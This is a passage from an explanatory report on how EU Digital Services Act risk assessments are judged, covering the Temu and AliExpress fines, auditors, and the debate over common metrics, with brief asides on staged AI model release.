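| Fewer friend suggestions | 20% less | 15% more |
| A limit on repeated recommendations | 18% less | 15% less |

In the threshold case, fewer friend suggestions could backfire, because each abusive friend makes up a larger share of a user's contacts. The sharing prompt has the best average result if the probability of branching is above about 41%. An assessor who has no good basis for estimating that probability may still prefer the limit on recommendations, because it helps in both the branching and threshold cases, even though it gives up some of the possible benefit.

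Reversible steps are also worth more when the estimates disagree, since the company can correct a mistake. It can undo a change to a feed within a day, although some effects last longer. In the X experiment, users kept following the activists the algorithm had shown them. A company can't recall an AI model once others have downloaded it. One measure in the survey by Uuk and colleagues that addresses this is staged release, in which a company first offers a powerful model to only a few users for a few purposes, then widens access as monitoring gives it more confidence.

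Before starting, the company should also write down which results would make it reconsider. For the video filter, these *triggers* might be a measured drop in exposure of less than 0.4 points, or more than one wrongful removal in twenty. With 10,000 users per group, chance would set off the first trigger about 6% of the time even if the true drop were 0.8 points, so that trigger should lead to a review and a larger test rather than automatic withdrawal. The most severe risks may justify a stricter rule. Between 51% and 78% of the surveyed experts, depending on the risk, favoured limits set by a third party that, if crossed, would immediately halt an AI model's development or release.

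### The costs of caution

Critics object that this reasoning overlooks the harms of acting too soon. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, argues that age-check laws may restrict adults' free speech more than they protect minors, because minors are especially good at using VPNs. Free VPNs also carry security risks. In Ofcom's research, only 5% of children said they had used a VPN in the previous six months to get around age limits, though children may under-report this. The argument about adults doesn't depend on how many minors use VPNs, because showing identification burdens every adult who has to do it, even if the checks work perfectly.

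Delay can cause deaths as well as inconvenience. If a medical AI model would prevent ten deaths a month, a safety test that postponed its release by three months would lead to 30 deaths. The test would still be justified if it lowered the chance of a failure that would kill 1,000 people from 5% to 1%, because it would prevent 40 deaths on average. If it lowered the chance only to 3%, it would prevent 20, too few to justify the delay. The sepsis experiment involves a similar choice, since software that treated every patient would miss no cases but would cost $4,000 per patient, four times the target.

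The objection is a good reason to measure the downsides of safeguards, but not to skip testing them. In the filter example, leaving 10,000 users without the filter means about 80 more of them see harmful videos each week. Without comparing these users with those who have the filter, the platform could impose a useless filter on 50 million people or abandon one that would have protected 400,000 of them.

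## Judging whether an assessment is good enough

Companies write their own assessments, so regulators, auditors and outside readers have to judge them. They need to separate how dangerous the service is from whether the company studied the danger properly, because a poor study can reach the right answer by luck. METR, for instance, agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models was low, but found the company's report inadequate for ruling out misalignment.

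Article 34 requires providers to assess their risks "diligently", a word the DSA does not define. In 2026, the Commission began to show what the word means by fining the online marketplaces Temu and AliExpress.

### The Temu decision

Temu is a Chinese-owned marketplace on which many traders sell cheap goods. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, complained about it in May 2024, and the Commission opened proceedings that October. On 28 May 2026 it fined Temu €200 million, the first DSA fine for a poor risk assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu's 2024 assessment had three faults:

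- It relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu's own service, such as public reports and product tests.
- It seriously underestimated how often EU consumers were likely to come across illegal products.
- It did not properly examine how Temu's design could spread such products, for example through its recommender system or through influencers who promote them.

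A platform that relies on general information can easily underestimate its own risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of products across all marketplaces are illegal, but 10% of products on one marketplace are. If that marketplace cites the average, it understates its own risk fivefold, even though the average is accurate.

Temu pays influencers commission on the sales they bring in. Catalina Goanta, a researcher at Utrecht University, says the Commission had never acknowledged influencer marketing as a risk factor under Article 34 before the Temu case, according to Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*. Goanta argues that a marketplace must understand the consequences of its operations even when they occur on other platforms. Risks that cross platforms are harder to trace, because a video on one company's service may lead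 to a purchase on another's.

Much of the Commission's evidence came from mystery shopping by an independent testing organisation, which bought products from Temu on the Commission's behalf. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to severe risks, because they contained too much of a restricted chemical or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. Customs and market surveillance authorities also supplied data showing high rates of non-compliance in the categories tested. The Commission compared this evidence with Temu's documents, including an interim assessment from 2025.

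Temu called the fine "disproportionate" and said the decision concerned its first assessment and "does not reflect the current state of our systems". Two Temu companies have appealed (Tar and Crofts, 2026, *Temu companies appealing €200m EU fine*). Temu's current systems have little bearing on whether it was diligent in 2024. It could more plausibly argue that nobody had yet told companies what a diligent assessment looked like, but a marketplace should be able to think of testing some of its chargers without official guidance.

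### What product tests can show

The Commission's press release does not state how many products the testers bought, how they chose them or exactly how many failed. To see why this matters, suppose testers buy 50 chargers and 40 fail. If they picked them at random from all the chargers on sale, the true failure rate is probably between 67% and 89%. If they picked the ones that looked most suspicious, the result is weak evidence about chargers in general.

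Even a random sample of chargers can't show how many T-shirts are illegal. Suppose chargers and baby toys make up 2% of a marketplace's listings, and half of them are illegal. The illegal share of all listings could be 1%, if everything else is legal, or 50%, if half of everything else is illegal too. Testing only chargers and toys can't distinguish between these cases.

Inspection data can also mislead because officers tend to open parcels they already suspect. If they open 1% of parcels, and 30% of those contain illegal goods but only 5% of the unopened ones do, the overall rate is about 5%.

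BEUC's tests found toys with up to 240 times the legal limit of phthalates, chemicals linked to reproductive harm. That figure comes from the worst toy, so it is evidence of how severe the harm could be but not of how common such toys are.

The Commission concluded that EU consumers are "very likely to encounter illegal items on Temu". This could be true even if illegal products were a small share of listings. If 1% of listings were illegal and scattered at random, someone who scrolled past 300 listings would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one illegal product, while someone who bought five products would have a 5% chance of buying one.

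The tests are therefore better evidence about Temu's assessment than about its whole marketplace. To show that Temu had underestimated the risk, the Commission needed to find a serious problem that Temu could have found itself. Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks* quotes an official as saying the case was about whether Temu had the means to detect and stop illegal products, not about "100 or 200" of them. Measuring whether Temu is becoming safer would require random samples from every category, weighted by sales and taken at regular intervals.

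### Temu's action plan and the second case

The Commission accepted Temu's action plan on 26 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) lists its five measures. Temu will:

- analyse the risks on its own platform;
- use "reliable metrics" to check whether its safeguards reduce the spread of illegal products;
- assess the limits of its content moderation;
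- examine whether its recommender system spreads illegal goods;
- study how sellers use its features to promote them.

Temu has four months to carry out the plan and must also produce an interim assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026. These measures closely address the faults in the 2024 assessment but, as announced, set no limit on how many illegal products may remain. EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026) rightly notes that the Commission's acceptance doesn't establish that consumers' exposure has fallen.

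Three weeks later, the European Commission raised a second issue, Temu's safeguards under Article 35, in *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, dated 17 November. According to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026), Temu asks sellers for test reports on only a very small share of products and often doesn't check the reports it receives. Its moderators look mainly at the text of a listing and at Temu's own terms, not at whether the product is safe. When Temu closes a store, the trader can keep selling through other stores.

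An assessment is supposed to direct a company's attention to its worst risks. Temu correctly classed toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but, according to the Commission, did not give them priority in physical checks.

These findings are preliminary, and Temu can examine the file and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it again. Rijo (2026) points out in *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%* that the Commission published no percentages, counts or reference periods. Outsiders therefore can't tell how small a "very small share" is, or whether the faults persisted after the improvements Temu says it has made.

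Other parts of the investigation, including one on addictive design, were still open after the May decision. On 26 November Temu promised to stop making people play games such as "spin the wheel" before they can shop, according to the European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026). The promise falls under consumer law, so it doesn't settle the DSA case.

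### The AliExpress decision

On 20 July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress, another Chinese-owned marketplace, €550 million, the largest DSA fine up to that point. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) covers both the company's assessment and its safeguards. CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros* sets out the grounds in full, and they closely resemble those in the two Temu cases:

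| | Temu | AliExpress |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the assessment | General information about online shopping | A single metric, which did not show whether moderation worked |
| Main misjudgement | Underestimated how often consumers meet illegal products | Overestimated its system for detecting and removing them |
| Design | Did not properly assess recommendations and influencers | Did not properly assess recommendations and advertising |
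| Product checks | Few test reports, often unchecked (preliminary) | Sellers evaded checks by choosing the wrong category |
| Penalties for sellers | Traders kept selling through other stores (preliminary) | Stores stayed active after AliExpress had penalised them |

The Commission's summary does not name the metric AliExpress used, but a single figure could mislead. For example, a marketplace might accurately report that it removes 95% of detected illegal products within a day. If it detects only 10,000 out of 100,000, it still leaves 90,500 online. The figure would stay at 95% even if detection got much worse.

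AliExpress also failed to assess realistically whether it had enough moderators for their workload. In another invented example, software flags 200,000 listings a day, and 300 moderators can each review 400. Together they review 120,000 a day, so the backlog grows by 80,000 a day and reaches 2.4 million after 30 days. A newly flagged listing then waits 20 days for review. A shortage like this could explain why many illegal products stayed on AliExpress for weeks after detection, though the Commission doesn't attribute the delay to staffing alone.

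Some sellers deliberately listed products in the wrong category because the requirements there were more lenient. This also distorts measurement. If a seller lists an unsafe toy as a decoration, it won't appear in samples of the toy category, and the failure rate for toys will look lower than it is.

The two fines are a poor guide to which marketplace is more dangerous. The AliExpress fine covers two breaches, while Temu's covers one. The Commission also considered how many users were affected and for how long, and it treated the DSA's newness as a mitigating circumstance for AliExpress. PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026) notes that DSA fines have so far been well below the legal maximum.

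*AliExpress fined record €550m as EU Commission closes illegal products probe* (Tar, 2026) reports that AliExpress called its fine "disproportionate" and told DW that it planned to appeal. BEUC's *Commission’s findings on Temu is a first step* argues that Shein and Amazon also fail to take appropriate measures, but BEUC is a campaigner in this dispute, and the Commission has made no such finding against Amazon.

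### What auditors do

The Commission shares the checking with the auditors each service hires under Article 37. The service must give the auditors access to its data and premises and answer their questions.

The auditor reads internal documents, interviews staff and tests whether systems work as the company describes. It reaches a conclusion on each of the company's duties, from labelling advertisements to assessing systemic risks, and then gives an overall opinion. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A negative opinion could therefore reflect a gap in an advertising archive or neglect of child safety, so readers need to check which duty the company failed.

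Auditors aim for "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence. They can reach it fairly easily when checking whether a company published a report by a certain date, but much less easily when judging whether the company was diligent. The EU's rules for auditors contain no standard definitions, methods or datasets for judging diligence, and each auditor has largely taken its own approach, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, so two auditors could disagree about the same assessment without either breaking the rules.

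TikTok's first audit shows that an auditor can overlook whether a safety measure works. TikTok lets minors and parents set daily time limits, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that neither the company in its assessment nor the auditor considered whether this tool was effective. Documents released in US litigation show that TikTok's teams expected such tools to do little about harmful use by minors. An auditor who asked for TikTok's internal evaluations might have learned this years earlier.

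Payment is another concern, because an auditor that displeases a provider may lose next year's contract. The DSA offers some protection by limiting fees and repeat contracts, but the provider still chooses its auditor.

The best evidence that this matters comes from pollution control. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied factories in Gujarat, India, which normally hired their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that pollution was within the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

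The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment. It also dealt with smoke, which has a true concentration that a second inspector can measure. A risk to civic debate can't be checked that way, so a central fund would probably help most with duties that someone can recheck.

Auditors who depend on their clients can still be strict, as Pornhub's auditor was about age checks. But Pornhub did not change its position, so even a strict audit may have little effect unless a regulator acts on it.

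### What reviewers found in the published reports

Outside readers have reached similar conclusions about many companies' assessments. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reviewed the first reports from 19 services and found that many concentrated on what users post and neglected how the service works. Snap, for example, spent seven pages on physical and mental well-being but did not consider how its disappearing messages, its map of friends' locations or a feature that recommended adults to minors might contribute to harm. YouTube did examine whether its design could encourage addictive behaviour in children, but it listed its time-management tools without describing whether they reduced the problem.

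The Institute credits the companies with reporting on such risks for the first time. It recommends that they use evidence they already have, such as user surveys and product experiments, and that reviewers see the goals set for product teams. The goals are useful because if a team's target is to increase the time teenagers spend on an app, reviewers have good reason to doubt that it will push hard for a tool that reduces that time.

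Later assessments have improved little, at least in some areas. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive change in how companies dealt with risks to civic debate and elections. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) reports that ECNL read three rounds of assessments and concluded that, in their present form, they are unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability. These reviewers see only the public versions, so regulators may think better of some assessments.

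The European Board for Digital Services is supposed to draw common lessons from this material in its yearly reports, the first of which it published on 18 November 2025. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online* mentions findings on mental health, generative AI and intellectual property, and examples of safeguards, such as software that detects emojis used as code for selling drugs.

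The second report, from July 2026, is better organised because it groups safeguards by type of service, which lets a marketplace compare itself with other marketplaces. The Board again identifies no best practices, and it warns that nothing in the report is guidance on how to comply. It may have good reason for caution, because a company under investigation could cite the Board's praise as a defence. As a result, companies have now been through several rounds of assessments without learning from the Board which methods are good.

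The Board also identifies many risks from the companies' own assessments, although it consults audits, researchers and civil society too, so a risk that companies overlook is likely to appear less "prominent" than it is. For instance, if no marketplace had written about influencers before the Temu decision, a count of the risks in their assessments would have left out the risk from influencers.

### The dispute over a common method

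The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants consistent definitions and metrics, and says platforms can't develop comparable ones by themselves. At present each company can choose the measure that makes it look best. A common method would let readers compare companies. For example, if every marketplace had to report what share of randomly bought toys failed a safety test, parents could see whether Temu was worse than Amazon.

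A common method would also make the law easier to enforce. The Commission was somewhat lenient with AliExpress because the DSA was new. Published standards would weaken that excuse. They would also be fairer to companies, which now have to infer what "diligent" means from other companies' fines.

Critics of standardisation fear that companies would fill in the form without thinking about their risks. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said after the Temu decision that risk assessments "are not box-ticking exercises". A company that had to report on toys might make its toys safer and neglect its cosmetics. Standard forms also suit some services badly. Questions written for a video feed may not cover the risks of Snap's disappearing messages, and broader questions can encourage generic answers, which were one of the faults in Temu's assessment.

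Companies that use the same method may also all miss the same path to harm, just as companies that use the same AI model may all fail in the same way. But using different methods helps only if companies read one another's assessments, because Amazon's discovery of a risk doesn't protect Temu's customers until Temu hears of it.

The strongest objection is that the Commission would influence which lawful political posts companies demote if it prescribed how to measure threats to civic debate and fined companies whose scores were too high. A common test for chemicals in toys only measures compliance with an existing legal limit, but the law sets no such limit for civic debate. If the Commission did this, Griffin and Palumbo's concerns about political judgement would apply to the measurement as well as to the choice of safeguards.

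The UK has gone further towards a common method. Ofcom's guidance under the Online Safety Act sets out a four-step process in which services rate each of 17 kinds of priority illegal content as a high, medium, low or negligible risk. The guidance also lists features, such as livestreaming, that evidence links to particular crimes. A company that adopts the measures in Ofcom's codes of practice counts as complying with the corresponding safety duties.

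This gives companies much more certainty than the DSA does, but it also gives them a reason to do no more than the codes recommend. The UK's approach also does not fully address the concern about speech. Its duties cover illegal content and the protection of children but include no general category for harm to civic debate, so Ofcom has largely avoided the subject on which a common method would be most controversial.

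The EU already has something similar for children. In July 2025 the Commission adopted guidelines on protecting minors under a separate article of the DSA, and it uses them as a benchmark for enforcement, according to the European Board for Digital Services.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes that the Commission, national governments, platforms, researchers and civil society agree on priority metrics for the next round of assessments. If they did this before every round, civil society groups could help refine the standards as they learned which metrics companies were gaming and which harms the metrics missed. Smaller groups would need funding to take part, or the best-funded organisations would set the standards. Changing a metric also makes new results hard to compare with earlier ones, so companies should report both the old and new versions for at least one round.

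The case for a common method is therefore strongest where the law already defines the harm, as it does for unsafe products or child abuse material. For civic debate, regulators could instead require each company to publish its definition of harm, its evidence and what would change its conclusions. Assessments would be harder to compare, but readers could challenge a company's view of good debate without regulators imposing an official one.

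### Questions to ask of an assessment

1. *Does the evidence come from this service?* Temu relied on general information about online shopping.
2. *Has anyone checked the estimates independently?* Mystery shoppers found problems that Temu had seriously underestimated.
3. *Does it examine the service's design?* Snap wrote mainly about content, and Temu did not properly assess its influencer programme.
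4. *Do the metrics show how much harm remains?* AliExpress's only metric did not.
5. *Does each rating cover a single path to harm?* TikTok gave one rating to dangerous challenges, extended use and repeated exposure.
6. *Has the company tested its safeguards?* TikTok's first assessment described a screen-time tool without considering whether it worked.
7. *Can people get round them?* Sellers on AliExpress chose the wrong category, and traders on Temu could use another store.
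8. *Are there enough staff?* AliExpress did not realistically compare its moderators with their workload.
9. *Did a high rating change what the company did?* According to the Commission's preliminary findings, Temu called toys high-risk but did not check them first.
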